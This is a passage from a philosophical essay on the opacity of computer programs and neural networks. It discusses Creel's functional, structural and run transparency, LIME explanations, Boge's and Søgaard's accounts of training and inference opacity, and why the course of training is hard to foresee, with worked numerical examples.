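Some faults arise in the hardware during a run, rather than in the algorithm or the code. Scientists send telescopes up on balloons to measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, cosmic rays can flip bits, the ones and zeros in which a computer stores data. An eight-bit memory cell holds the number 5 as 00000101, and if a ray flips the first bit, the number becomes 133. Reading the program would not reveal this error. According to Creel, the experimenters use circuits that are less prone to such flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

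Her other example is the risk scores that some American courts use to set bail or decide sentences. The scores estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and they often count earlier arrests. Suppose two men have committed the same offences, but one lives where the police make twice as many arrests. His record shows four arrests instead of two, so he gets a higher score. If the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the score carries that bias into the sentence. Creel argues that neither the algorithm nor the code would show this, since both may do exactly what their designers intended.

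A complete log of the run would not show the bias either, because it would contain the number 4 but nothing about how the police patrol. Creel recognises this when she says that people need to know how the data was collected. But that makes run transparency very broad, since it then includes facts about policing as well as memory chips. Finding the bias in the score takes knowledge of arrests, which an electrical engineer who can protect a computer from cosmic rays may not have.

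### What Creel takes from Marr

David Marr, whose questions Zednik also used, explained information-processing systems at three levels, and one of his examples was a cash register. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The level of representation and algorithm describes how it adds, for instance with decimal digits and a rule for carrying. The hardware level describes what carries out those steps, such as metal wheels or transistors.

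In a footnote, Creel writes that functional transparency resembles Marr's algorithmic level and run transparency resembles his hardware level. Structural transparency has no counterpart in Marr, which makes sense because he studied vision, and the brain is not written in a programming language. Run transparency is narrower than Marr's hardware level because it concerns a single run, not how a type of machine works in general, but wider because it includes the input data.

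*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls Creel's account a refinement and extension of ideas that go back to Marr. That description fits the algorithm and everything below it. But none of Creel's three forms of transparency corresponds to Marr's computational level, so a person could have all three without knowing why addition is the right operation for a cash register.

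### Why following the steps is not enough

Creel developed her account partly against Humphreys, who had described some computations as too fast for people to follow. She replies that speed does not matter, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. Creel grants that Humphreys might agree, and his 2009 definitions do not mention speed.

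Humphreys had also suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel answers that some programs are so long that checking them could take more than a lifetime, however slowly they ran. Assuming unlimited time doesn't help people who have to check real programs.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) makes a more practical proposal. He considers a model simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation needed for a prediction in a reasonable time. He notes that this could refer either to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single prediction, which can differ greatly. For example, a decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every path through the tree has 20 questions, a doctor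 can trace one patient's diagnosis in a few minutes, even though the whole tree can contain more than a million questions.

Creel objects that tracing one path does not make a whole program transparent. The easiest path to follow might immediately produce an error message and teach a person almost nothing about the rest of the program. Humphreys and Lipton could require that a person be able to follow every path, and Creel allows that Lipton may have meant this. But there can be infinitely many inputs, so nobody can try them all. To know how a program will treat untried inputs, a person needs something like a map of its parts and how they work together, and Creel calls this kind of knowledge structural transparency.

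Breaking a program into steps may also fail to reveal the algorithm. For example, a program might take two numbers and replace them with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second. It repeats this until the second number is 0, then reports the first. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and reports 6. A schoolchild can do every step without noticing that the program finds the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. To see why it works, she has to realize that any number dividing both 48 and 18 also divides the remainder, 12, so the numbers that divide both members of the pair stay the same throughout.

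Creel concludes that Humphreys was wrong to expect that someone who understands the steps will understand the algorithm. This is slightly unfair, because his 2004 account of transparency required the steps to be acceptable in combination as well as individually, and the schoolchild has checked them only individually. Creel makes a stronger point when she says that almost any program is easy to break into functions or lines, since programmers write it that way, and that doing so often explains little.

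Lipton's second notion of transparency, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Creel says that structural transparency captures the best features of both decomposability and simulatability. Lipton warns against trusting intuitive explanations too much. For example, a linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model predicts the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so the weight may not show how vaccination affects that risk.

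### Locating errors in climate models

Lenhard and Winsberg use a different criterion, analytic understanding, which scientists have if they can say how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole model. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, reports several of their reasons why climate scientists cannot achieve this. The sub-models interact throughout a simulation, so a bad result may come from the cloud sub-model, the vegetation sub-model, or the two together. Programmers also develop each new part to work with the parts already there. Later parts can therefore come to depend on a kludge that once compensated for an error, and removing it may make the model worse.

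Creel regards analytic understanding as an insufficient version of structural transparency, because a person can locate a success or failure without knowing how it comes about. She illustrates this with Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and returns the governing party to power. Someone can trace a correct prediction to the economy and still not know why voters behave that way. The example does not quite fit, because the missing knowledge is about voters, and the model itself might be simple enough to work through on paper.

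Climate science provides a better example of her point. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado found that their model produced surface temperatures that were too high when they gave it new emissions data. As O'Loughlin reports, they ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced most of the problem to the component that produces clouds. This showed them where to look, but they also needed to know that the component responds to aerosols (fine particles in the air) to understand why the new data had caused the problem.

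The same case counts against Lenhard and Winsberg's pessimism. They could reply that nobody has shown exactly how much of the error came from the clouds alone. O'Loughlin answers that this reply would work against any diagnosis, which would have made it pointless for them to look for evidence in actual climate models. He also notes that they admit scientists tracked down some errors. Their argument gives good reasons why diagnosis is difficult and resource-intensive, but it does not establish that it is impossible.

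### Whether the three forms come apart

Creel claims that a system can have each form of transparency without the others. Run transparency is the easiest to separate from the other two. Suppose a statistician publishes a ten-line program for averaging patients' ages, and a hospital runs it on private records and releases only the result, 54.9. She understands the algorithm and the code completely, but she doesn't know that nine of the ten patients were 50 and that a clerk typed 99 for the tenth because the age was missing. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* gives a real example, Appel and Haken's program for the four-colour theorem. The article treats the program's algorithm and code as fully transparent in Creel's sense, although nobody can check by hand what the program did when it ran.

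Someone can also know the algorithm without knowing how the code realises it. A compiler can turn a readable insertion sort into machine instructions, rearranging them to save time. A person who has only those instructions, and the programmer's word that they sort a list by insertion, knows which algorithm the program carries out but may not know which instructions compare items and which move them.

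A person can have partial run transparency without functional or structural transparency. For example, a technician may maintain a computer that runs a program whose code she has never seen. From the records of the input files and memory checks, she can tell that a faulty disk damaged one file on Tuesday and made that day's output wrong. She knows what went wrong on that run, but not everything the program did.

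Structural transparency without functional transparency is much harder to find. Creel defines structural transparency as knowing how the code realises the algorithm, and it is difficult to see how anyone could know that without knowing the algorithm. The schoolchild with 48 and 18 is not an example, although she understands every line. If an algorithm is just a sequence of steps, she knows the algorithm and just doesn't know what it achieves, so she has functional transparency too. If knowing the algorithm includes knowing what it achieves, she lacks structural transparency as well, because she doesn't understand how the code brings about its result.

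Creel's argument for this case relies only on breaking a program into parts, which she calls a partial form of structural transparency. Her claim is right for this partial form, because people can know a program's parts and how they connect without knowing what rule the whole program follows. Full structural transparency, though, appears to include functional transparency.

### Two algorithms in one system

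In a footnote, Creel applies functional transparency to both the learning algorithm and the learned algorithm in a machine learning system, and encourages readers to make further divisions where these help. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" only for the learning algorithm. He explains that researchers can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single best solution, even on data they have never seen. When he wrote, they had no such guarantee for deep networks and, he added, did not understand how the training methods worked.

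The footnote matters more than its placement suggests. If there are two algorithms, each has its own realisation and runs, so one has to ask about all three forms of transparency for each algorithm.

| | Learning procedure | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | By what rule does training change the weights? | What rule leads from inputs to outputs? |
| Structural | How does the training code carry out that rule? | How do the architecture and weights realise the learned rule? |
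| Run | What happened in this training run, on which data and machine? | What happened when the network processed this input? |

For the network with a single weight, all six answers are easy. For example, the learning rule is gradient descent, and the learned rule is to multiply by about three. For other systems, the answers in one row can differ. In genetic programming, people know the rule that selects and recombines programs, because they wrote it, but may not know the rule the winning program follows. Without the second column, one would have to call the system both functionally transparent and functionally opaque.

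Creel's discussion of DeepDream, Google's tool for making pictures out of what an image-recognition network has learned, shows the same need. The researchers started from random noise and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's confidence score for a particular object, such as a dumbbell. The resulting dumbbells had arms attached, and the researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training images had someone holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed something about the data. But the data belonged to the training run, and the researchers learned about it by experimenting with the finished network. Risk scores raise the same question if a computer learned the scoring rule from past cases, since the skewed arrests might be in the training records, in the defendant's own file, or in both.

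The meaning of structural transparency is less clear for a trained network. The code that runs the network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, and it can stay the same when the weights change. If the weights count as data, the program is short and a programmer can understand it completely. But if they count as part of the program, nobody wrote the part that contains almost everything distinguishing one network from another. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) takes the second view and says that deep networks lack both structural and functional transparency, since it is unclear how the weights realise the learned algorithm. Creel writes that for smaller networks people can know, in one sense, how the code realises the algorithm, but that they lack functional transparency. The two accounts differ partly because they refer to different algorithms.

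### LIME as partial transparency

Creel wants her account to explain how a method can reduce opacity without removing it, and one of her examples is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain single predictions by any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. The method makes many altered copies of an input, records how the classifier responds to each, and fits a simple model to the responses. If f is the classifier, x the input and g a candidate for the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

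L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f, with more weight (πₓ) on copies close to x. Ω measures how complicated g is, which favors short explanations over long ones.

Suppose a classifier gives a patient with sneezing and a headache a 0.9 probability of flu. Deleting the sneezing from the record lowers the probability to 0.5, deleting the headache lowers it to 0.6, and deleting both lowers it to 0.2. The formula 0.2 + 0.4 × sneezing + 0.3 × headache, where each symptom is 1 if present and 0 if absent, fits all four probabilities. A doctor would learn from it that both symptoms counted towards the diagnosis and that sneezing counted more.

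Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such explanations can expose artifacts. They trained a classifier to tell whether messages from internet newsgroups were about Christianity or atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The high score would have misled people about how well the classifier would do elsewhere.

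In Creel's terms, LIME increases functional transparency for one decision without improving structural or run transparency. The classifier never builds LIME's simple formula, so the formula does not describe its inner workings. The claim that LIME increases functional transparency is in tension with her criticism of Humphreys and Lipton, where she argued that understanding one path is no substitute for understanding the whole. She can answer that she claims only a partial gain. But then functional transparency cannot just mean knowing which algorithm a program carries out, because a doctor who sees LIME's list of three symptoms does not know that.

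The list may also be misleading. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 if the patient has both symptoms or neither, and 0.1 if the patient has only one. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear formula is a constant 0.5, so neither symptom seems to matter, although deleting either would reverse the diagnosis. Giving more weight to the copies nearest the original helps, but somebody has to decide how much more. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged there may be no faithful linear explanation when a classifier behaves very irregularly even close to the input.

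They also considered LIME fairly robust to the random choice of altered copies. Later work was less reassuring. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, including this sampling, and argued that an uncertain explanation can also cast doubt on the classifier. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) concluded that most available methods would at best be reliable locally but misleading about the model as a whole.

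*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects to explaining a model with a second model that is supposed to copy most of what the first one does. It recommends using a model that people can understand from the start. That is sensible advice where a simple model works about as well, but it cannot help people who already depend on a complicated one. For climate science, *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* (2023) suggests that AI researchers also learn from physics-based models, which gained trust partly because scientists could sometimes trace errors to particular components. Tracing errors this way is close to the analytic understanding that Lenhard and Winsberg thought was out of reach.

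### The reasons for a design

Someone with all three forms of transparency may still lack important knowledge. She may understand an insertion sort, its code and every run so far, but not know why the programmer chose it over merge sort, which divides a list in half, sorts each half and combines the results. For a million numbers in random order, insertion sort moves numbers about 250 billion times, while merge sort needs only about 20 million comparisons. But if the list is already almost in order, insertion sort needs little more than a million comparisons and is the better choice. The algorithm and code may not show whether the programmer knew the lists would arrive almost in order or used the only method they remembered.

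Creel could reply that her subject is how a system works and that a programmer's motives are part of its history. A skilled person can often judge a choice without knowing the motive. For example, someone who knows the mathematics of sorting can tell when insertion sort is a good idea, whatever the programmer was thinking. The programmer's stated motive might also be unreliable. Lipton observes that people can explain their decisions, but that their explanations are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them.

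This reply works for sorting because the theory is so complete, but it works badly for kludges. Lenhard writes that heavily kludged software becomes opaque because people can hardly disentangle the reasons for particular pieces of code, which made sense only in the circumstances of the time. A programmer who reads the humidity cap in the climate model can see exactly when it takes effect, but she cannot tell whether it is safe to remove. The same would be true if an AI system had written the cap. If she deletes it, a successful run shows only that the model works without it under the conditions she tried. If the cap was there to prevent a crash that occurs once in a thousand simulated years, she is unlikely to find out by testing.

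## How a network learned and what it learned

Gradient descent sets the weights in a neural network, so nobody had a reason for any particular weight, whereas whoever wrote the humidity cap in the climate model had a reason for it, even if nobody remembers it now. People can still ask how training arrived at a weight or what the network does with it, and two philosophers have built accounts of opacity on questions like these. In 2022 Florian Boge separated h-opacity, which concerns how a network learns, from w-opacity, which concerns what it learned. Anders Søgaard later separated training opacity from inference opacity. H-opacity and training opacity are similar forms of process opacity. W-opacity and inference opacity both concern the product, but they are less similar than they seem.

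### Boge's particle-physics example

Boge describes h-opacity as concerning how data change the function a network computes. He regards it as continuous with the opacity of computer simulations, since both come from the complexity of an algorithm. W-opacity is ignorance of which features of the data a network has come to rely on. Boge treats the two as dimensions of one problem because the same learning process produces both.

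W-opacity concerns both the network and the subject it models. Scientists give meanings to the symbols in a traditional model, whereas users of a neural network give meanings to its inputs and outputs but generally not to its weights. If the network predicts well, its weights may reflect something important about the subject that nobody has identified.

Boge takes his main example from Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*. They trained networks to pick out simulated collisions that produced hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons. A more ordinary process, which produces a pair of top quarks, leaves the same kinds of particles in the detector, so a classifier has to go by how the particles move. The physicists described each collision by 21 low-level features, mostly momenta and angles that a detector measures. From these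 they calculated seven high-level features, the masses of particles that might have existed briefly before decaying. If a particle A decays into B and C, its mass follows from their energies E and momenta p:

m_A² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

Suppose that B and C each have energy 5 and momentum 3, in suitable units. If they fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and A had a mass of 10. If they fly off in the same direction, their total momentum is 6 and A had a mass of 8. The masses calculated this way should cluster around the new boson's mass only for collisions that produced it.

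Baldi and colleagues compared a deep network with a shallow one, which has a single hidden layer, and with boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They mainly scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random collision with the new particles above a random one without them. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Low-level features only | Masses only | Both |
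|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the masses to the low-level features raised the shallow network's score by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues took this to suggest that deep networks were "automatically discovering the insight" that physicists had put into the masses. The deep network had also found something more, since it scored only 0.800 with the masses alone. The shallow network mostly selected collisions with masses close to the expected values, whereas the deep network also kept some with masses far from those values. The physicists thought the deep network had probably found further ways to rule out ordinary collisions, but did not identify them.

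These scores are indirect evidence, because a network that relies on some other combination of momenta could do as well as one that uses the masses. The physicists also trained networks to calculate the masses from the low-level features, and a deep network had an average squared error of 0.082. But a shallow network reached 0.089, so this does not show that the deep classifier calculates masses when it sorts collisions. In a second test, with hypothetical supersymmetric particles, the gap between deep and shallow networks was much smaller. From low-level features alone, the best deep network scored 0.876 and the shallow one 0.867, so there was apparently less for a deep network to learn.

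Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, cites more direct evidence from the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek. They removed information from the data and checked whether a network could still tell new particles from known ones. Their method, data planing, reweights the collisions until every value of a chosen quantity is equally common. If a mass of 100 occurs nine times as often as a mass of 50, each collision with a mass of 100 counts one ninth as much. For one kind of new particle, the network failed completely once they planed away the mass. For another kind, it still did better than guessing until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off, so it had evidently been using both quantities.

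Planing can only test for quantities that somebody has thought of. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) considers networks that use quantities nobody has thought of. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Machine learning researchers use his name for networks that rely on features which don't hold up beyond the data they were trained and tested on. Boge's "actually smart Hans" is a network that relies on features that do hold up, but for which people have no concept. Scientists could make a discovery with such a network and be unable to explain it.

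### Boge's criterion of independence

Boge has to show that w-opacity is distinct from h-opacity. He counts two features of a process's opacity as independent if people can address them with separate sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. He compares total opacity to a function O(h, w), in which one can hold either variable fixed while studying the other.

Boge supports this with two studies. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information a network's layers carried about the input and the right answer during training. They reported that the layers first gained information about the answer and then lost information about the input. Their data were dots on a sphere that could have represented almost anything, so the study was about how networks learn, not what they learn. Later researchers found that the result depends heavily on the neurons' activation function.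 Boge can accept this because he needs only an example of such a study, not a correct general theory. In the second study, on planing, the variables were physical quantities such as mass, and the network's development during training played no part.

This criterion is rather easy to satisfy. One historian might investigate a bank's collapse through its loans and another through its directors' letters. Their studies would share no variables, but the loans might explain everything in the letters. Boge's two studies show that people can make progress on either question alone, but not that someone who fully understood how the data had shaped a network could still not know what it had learned. Boge himself says that many methods for explaining networks reduce both kinds of opacity at once.

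### Søgaard's test for sources of opacity

Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, gives more exact definitions:

- A network is inference-opaque when human experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it predicts an output y as a result of an input x.
- A network is training-opaque when human experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters came about as a result of its training data.

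Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor who diagnoses cancer. She might explain the diagnosis from the case in front of her, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or from her experience, by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. In Creel's terms, both of Søgaard's definitions concern functional transparency, and he leaves code and hardware aside.

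Søgaard asks which properties of deep networks are enough, on their own, to make a model opaque. To test a property, Søgaard starts from a transparent model, adds the property in the most natural way, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a deep network would be a poor test, because another property might keep the network opaque.

His transparent models are small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. Suppose the word "good" appears in 8 of 10 favourable film reviews and 2 of 10 unfavourable ones. If both kinds are equally common, a new review containing the word is four times as likely to be favourable as unfavourable.

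| Property | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values that vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs not proportional to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality: parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on one small batch after another | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

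Size causes inference opacity because people can keep only a few reasons in mind. Someone can explain a verdict on a short review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but not if thousands of words contributed. A decision tree with a million questions is opaque for the same reason. But size does not make training opaque, because each probability in a huge naive Bayes classifier still comes from a count, such as 8 out of 10, that anyone can repeat.

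Continuity does not by itself make a model opaque, since naive Bayes classifiers work with continuous probabilities and are transparent when small. Nonlinearity does not either, since small decision trees are nonlinear and transparent. Søgaard also gives an example of two threshold rules applied in sequence. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. After a minute's thought, most people can see that 10 stays 10, 20 becomes 83 and 40 becomes 499. A long chain of such rules would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes this to size.

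Instrumentality might seem a better candidate, since nobody assigns a meaning to the neurons in a network's middle layers. Søgaard replies that scientists constantly combine several variables into one. Mass, for example, is volume times density, and a small decision tree that used mass would still be easy to follow. If a neuron combines so many inputs that nobody can say what it stands for, he again blames size.

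Incrementality matters because each update in gradient descent starts from the weights left by earlier updates. Changing the order of the examples can therefore change the final weights, unlike a count, which is the same in any order. Søgaard considers even a network with two weights training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have moved each weight, in an order that nobody recorded. Some incremental methods do not depend on order. ID5R, for example, builds a decision tree from examples taken one at a time, but it always arrives at the same tree, whatever their order.

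The test adds one property at a time, so it could miss opacity that comes from a combination of properties. Søgaard replies that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties, and he hypothesizes that none exists. Boge disagrees, writing that even in rather small networks it is not initially clear what the individual units do. But Boge says only "initially", so an expert might still work it out, and Søgaard's definition does not specify how long an inspection may take. Conway's Game of Life also challenges Søgaard's hypothesis, since its rules are short but its patterns are very hard to understand. He could answer that a pattern becomes hard to understand only after many rounds, and that the number of rounds is a kind of size. His hypothesis would then be hard to refute, because nearly anything difficult to understand is large in some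 respect.

### Two identical networks

Søgaard also argues that a network's training history makes no difference to its inference opacity. His argument is short, and its premises are easier to judge when written out:

1. Training has left network A with a certain set of weights.
2. Computers set a network's starting weights at random, so by chance a network B with the same architecture could start with exactly those weights, before any training.
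3. A and B respond to every input through the same calculations, and an expert who inspects them will find nothing in one that is missing from the other.
4. Whether a network is inference-opaque depends on what experts can say about it on inspection.
5. Therefore A and B are equally inference-opaque, although A has a training history and B has none.
6. The same reasoning applies to any trained network, so inference opacity does not depend on training history.

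The coincidence in the second premise is extremely improbable. If each weight can take 65,536 values, all equally likely, the chance of matching even two weights is about one in 4.3 billion. For GPT-2's 1.6 billion weights, the chance is one in a number with more than seven billion digits. Some methods of choosing starting weights draw from a narrow range, so they could never produce a match if training moved any weight outside that range. But the argument requires only that B be possible, and an engineer could create B by typing in the weights.

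The fourth premise is easier to question, because what experts can say about a network depends on what they already know. The DeepDream researchers could explain the arms on their dumbbells by guessing what the training photographs showed. An expert who knows A's history therefore seems better placed than one who knows only that B came about by chance, but information about the photographs would help just as much with B, which draws the same arms for the same inputs. Knowing a network's history can help experts interpret it, but it helps just as much with an identical network that lacks that history.

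Søgaard argues that once a network's weights are fixed, how they came about makes no further difference to how readable the network is. The training method may still affect readability through the weights it produces. For example, a method that drives most weights to zero may well produce a network that people find easier to read. Søgaard's conclusion is also only about readability, not about how risky it is to rely on a network.

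The two networks also show a difference between inference opacity and w-opacity. B has not learned anything, so if w-opacity is literally ignorance of what a network learned, it applies only to A. Boge could instead define it as ignorance of which features a network's outputs depend on. Then A and B would be equally w-opaque, and w-opacity would be much closer to inference opacity.

### Is deep learning's opacity unique?

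Boge (2022) argues that AI has brought a new dimension of opacity, because it is unclear what information an AI system extracts from data. He contrasts AI with computer simulation. Scientists build a simulation by turning their concepts of what they are studying into equations and code. The result may be hard to follow, but people wrote the program that connects the starting values to the outcome. A network learns this connection from data, and people may not know what it has learned.

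Søgaard objects that researchers commonly attribute inference opacity to other learning methods too, such as stacked ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. He writes that if w-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from inference opacity, but he does not try to say how. He concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them.

Boge and Søgaard are partly making different comparisons. Boge compares networks with simulations and traditional scientific models, while Søgaard compares them with other kinds of machine learning. W-opacity could therefore be new relative to simulations and traditional models but already familiar in machine learning. Boge has since conceded much of Søgaard's point, allowing that what he finds special about deep networks may hold for any system that combines complex learning with a very general family of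 functions. He also accepts that essential opacity occurs without AI, and that scientific methods could be inherently opaque before AI. For example, even the makers of a measuring instrument usually understand its detailed workings only up to a point.

The contrast with simulation is not perfectly sharp either. The chemical engineers Lenhard described adjusted their code to compensate for errors in software they could not see. Their adjustments worked because they reflected something about those errors, but the engineers could not have said what. A program that people wrote therefore seems to have a small amount of w-opacity. But the engineers made a limited number of adjustments to a model with a theoretical basis, whereas training sets every weight in a network.

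W-opacity therefore seems to be a matter of degree. The particle-physics scores are further evidence of this, since the decision trees and the shallow network also learned from the low-level features but gained much more when physicists supplied the masses. The better a method is at finding useful features by itself, the more features it may have found that people don't know about. Deep networks are very good at this, which supports Boge's concern even if his claim of uniqueness is too strong.

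### Knowing the procedure without understanding its course

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* appears to contradict both philosophers, because it holds that the procedure for training a network is transparent. People know the algorithm, and well-maintained code for it is widely available. Students in a first machine learning course often have to implement backpropagation, which calculates how a change in each weight would affect the loss. The trained network is opaque, according to the article, because in general nobody can work out the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.

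The article's claim and Boge's are compatible because a person can know a procedure without understanding the course it takes on a particular occasion. For example, one procedure halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, whereas starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. A child can carry out the procedure and check every line of the calculation but still have no idea why 27 takes so much longer. Similarly, the article is right that people know the training procedure, and Boge is right that they often don't understand how it changes a network. Stein and Raidl call this lack of understanding "learning opacity."

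Training opacity, as Søgaard defines it, can arise in an even simpler system. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that can consist of a single neuron. In this example, it has two weights and no bias (the constant that neurons usually add). It scores a point by computing the weighted sum of the point's coordinates, and classifies the point as positive if the score is above zero. The weights start at (0, 0), and whenever a positive point scores zero or less, the perceptron adds the point's coordinates to its weights. The training data are two positive points, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

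If (1, 0) comes first, its score is 0, so the perceptron adds it to the weights, which become (1, 0). The point (1, 1) then scores 1, so the weights don't change. If (1, 1) comes first, its score is also 0, and the weights become (1, 1). The point (1, 0) then scores 1, so the weights don't change.

| Order of the points | Final weights | Score for (−1, 2) | Classification of (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
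| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 | Not positive |
| (1, 1), then (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | Positive |

Both versions classify the training points correctly, and another pass through the data would change neither, but they disagree about (−1, 2). Anyone can read the finished perceptron's rule from its weights. With weights (1, 0), it checks whether the first coordinate is positive, and with weights (1, 1), it checks whether the sum of the coordinates is positive. But someone who has only the two data points cannot tell which rule training produced, because the data do not include the order in which the points were used.

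The final weights show the order of the points in this case, but they would not if there were a third positive point, (2, 1). If (1, 0) comes first, the weights end at (1, 0) whichever of the other two points comes next. A perceptron that happened to start at (1, 0) would also end there, without any updates. This is a small example of Søgaard's pair of identical networks. The weights are equally easy to read in every case, but they do not show which history produced them.

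*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* claims that people cannot know which algorithm a deep network carries out precisely because the network develops it autonomously during training. But the perceptron also learned its rule through training, and that rule is obvious, so training cannot be the whole explanation. Training does explain why nobody knows the rule in advance, as a programmer would. People have to work it out from the weights, which is easy with two weights but which they so far mostly cannot do with a billion.

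A record of which point came first would make the perceptron's history fully clear, so incrementality makes such a small model training-opaque only if that record is missing. Søgaard accepts that a training history can make a network's origins accessible, and he thinks this gives networks an advantage over people. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. A new patient's eyebrows may now influence her without her realising it. Nobody recorded the experiences that formed her judgement, but engineers can store a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

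A complete record of a large network's training would not be enough to explain how it learned. Søgaard estimates that for a network with n parameters trained on m batches of data, a summary of the training history would have to cover at least m × n² interactions. With a million parameters and a million batches, that is 10¹⁸ interactions. An engineer who replayed the run could look up any change to any weight, but each change depends on the values of the other weights at that moment, which in turn depend on all the earlier batches.

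## Which kinds of opacity deep learning already has

Creel's three forms of transparency, if applied to both the learning procedure and the trained network, help identify what an engineer with a complete record of a training run still does not understand. Skilled people can read nearly all of the learning procedure. They have more trouble predicting what it will do, and even more trouble understanding the trained network.

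### The update rule and the training code

Stein and Raidl write the rule for changing a weight in one line. In slightly simplified notation, it is

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · gᵢ(w, x, y)

Here ε is the learning rate, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight wᵢ. The slope depends on all the current weights, w, the current example, x, and its correct answer, y. Laboratories refine this rule, for instance by averaging recent slopes, but an engineer can write down the refined versions in a few lines too. The learning procedure is therefore functionally transparent.

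It is also structurally transparent, at least to the people who maintain the code. One programmer can read all of *nanochat*. A large laboratory's software spreads training over thousands of processors, and probably no single engineer knows all of it, but a team can understand it by dividing it up, much as mathematicians did with the classification of finite simple groups.

Errors in training code can be hard to notice, because a network may learn in spite of them. Suppose the code for the one-weight network from the introduction accidentally doubles every slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 4.2, back to 2.28 and up to 3.43, overshooting by less each time until it settles at 3. A correct program also arrives at 3, only sooner, so someone who sees just the finished weight has no reason to suspect the code.

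### Why the course of training is hard to foresee

People can know the update rule and still know surprisingly little about what happens when a computer applies it a million times. Stein and Raidl list several phenomena that researchers did not expect, even though they had full access to the training process. One is grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples while doing badly on new ones, and starts to get the new ones right only after much more training.

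Another is optimisation at the edge of stability. The one-weight network diverges if the learning rate is above 0.25, because its loss curve bends too sharply for larger steps. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that a large network's loss typically becomes more sharply curved during training until the learning rate is about at the corresponding limit, and that the loss keeps falling in the long run. One would expect the network to need a learning rate safely below that limit.

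To explain why training is so hard to understand, Stein and Raidl treat it as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how something changes over time. Its state is the list of weights, the update rule determines how the state changes, and the training data are its environment. Stein and Raidl find that training shares three properties that make complex systems in nature hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

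Their example of sensitivity to the starting point is the logistic map, which biologists use to study populations:

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

The size of the population in generation n is xₙ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 soon have little in common.

| Generation | Starting at 0.51 | Starting at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
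| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.357 |
| 10 | 0.53049 | 0.99577 |

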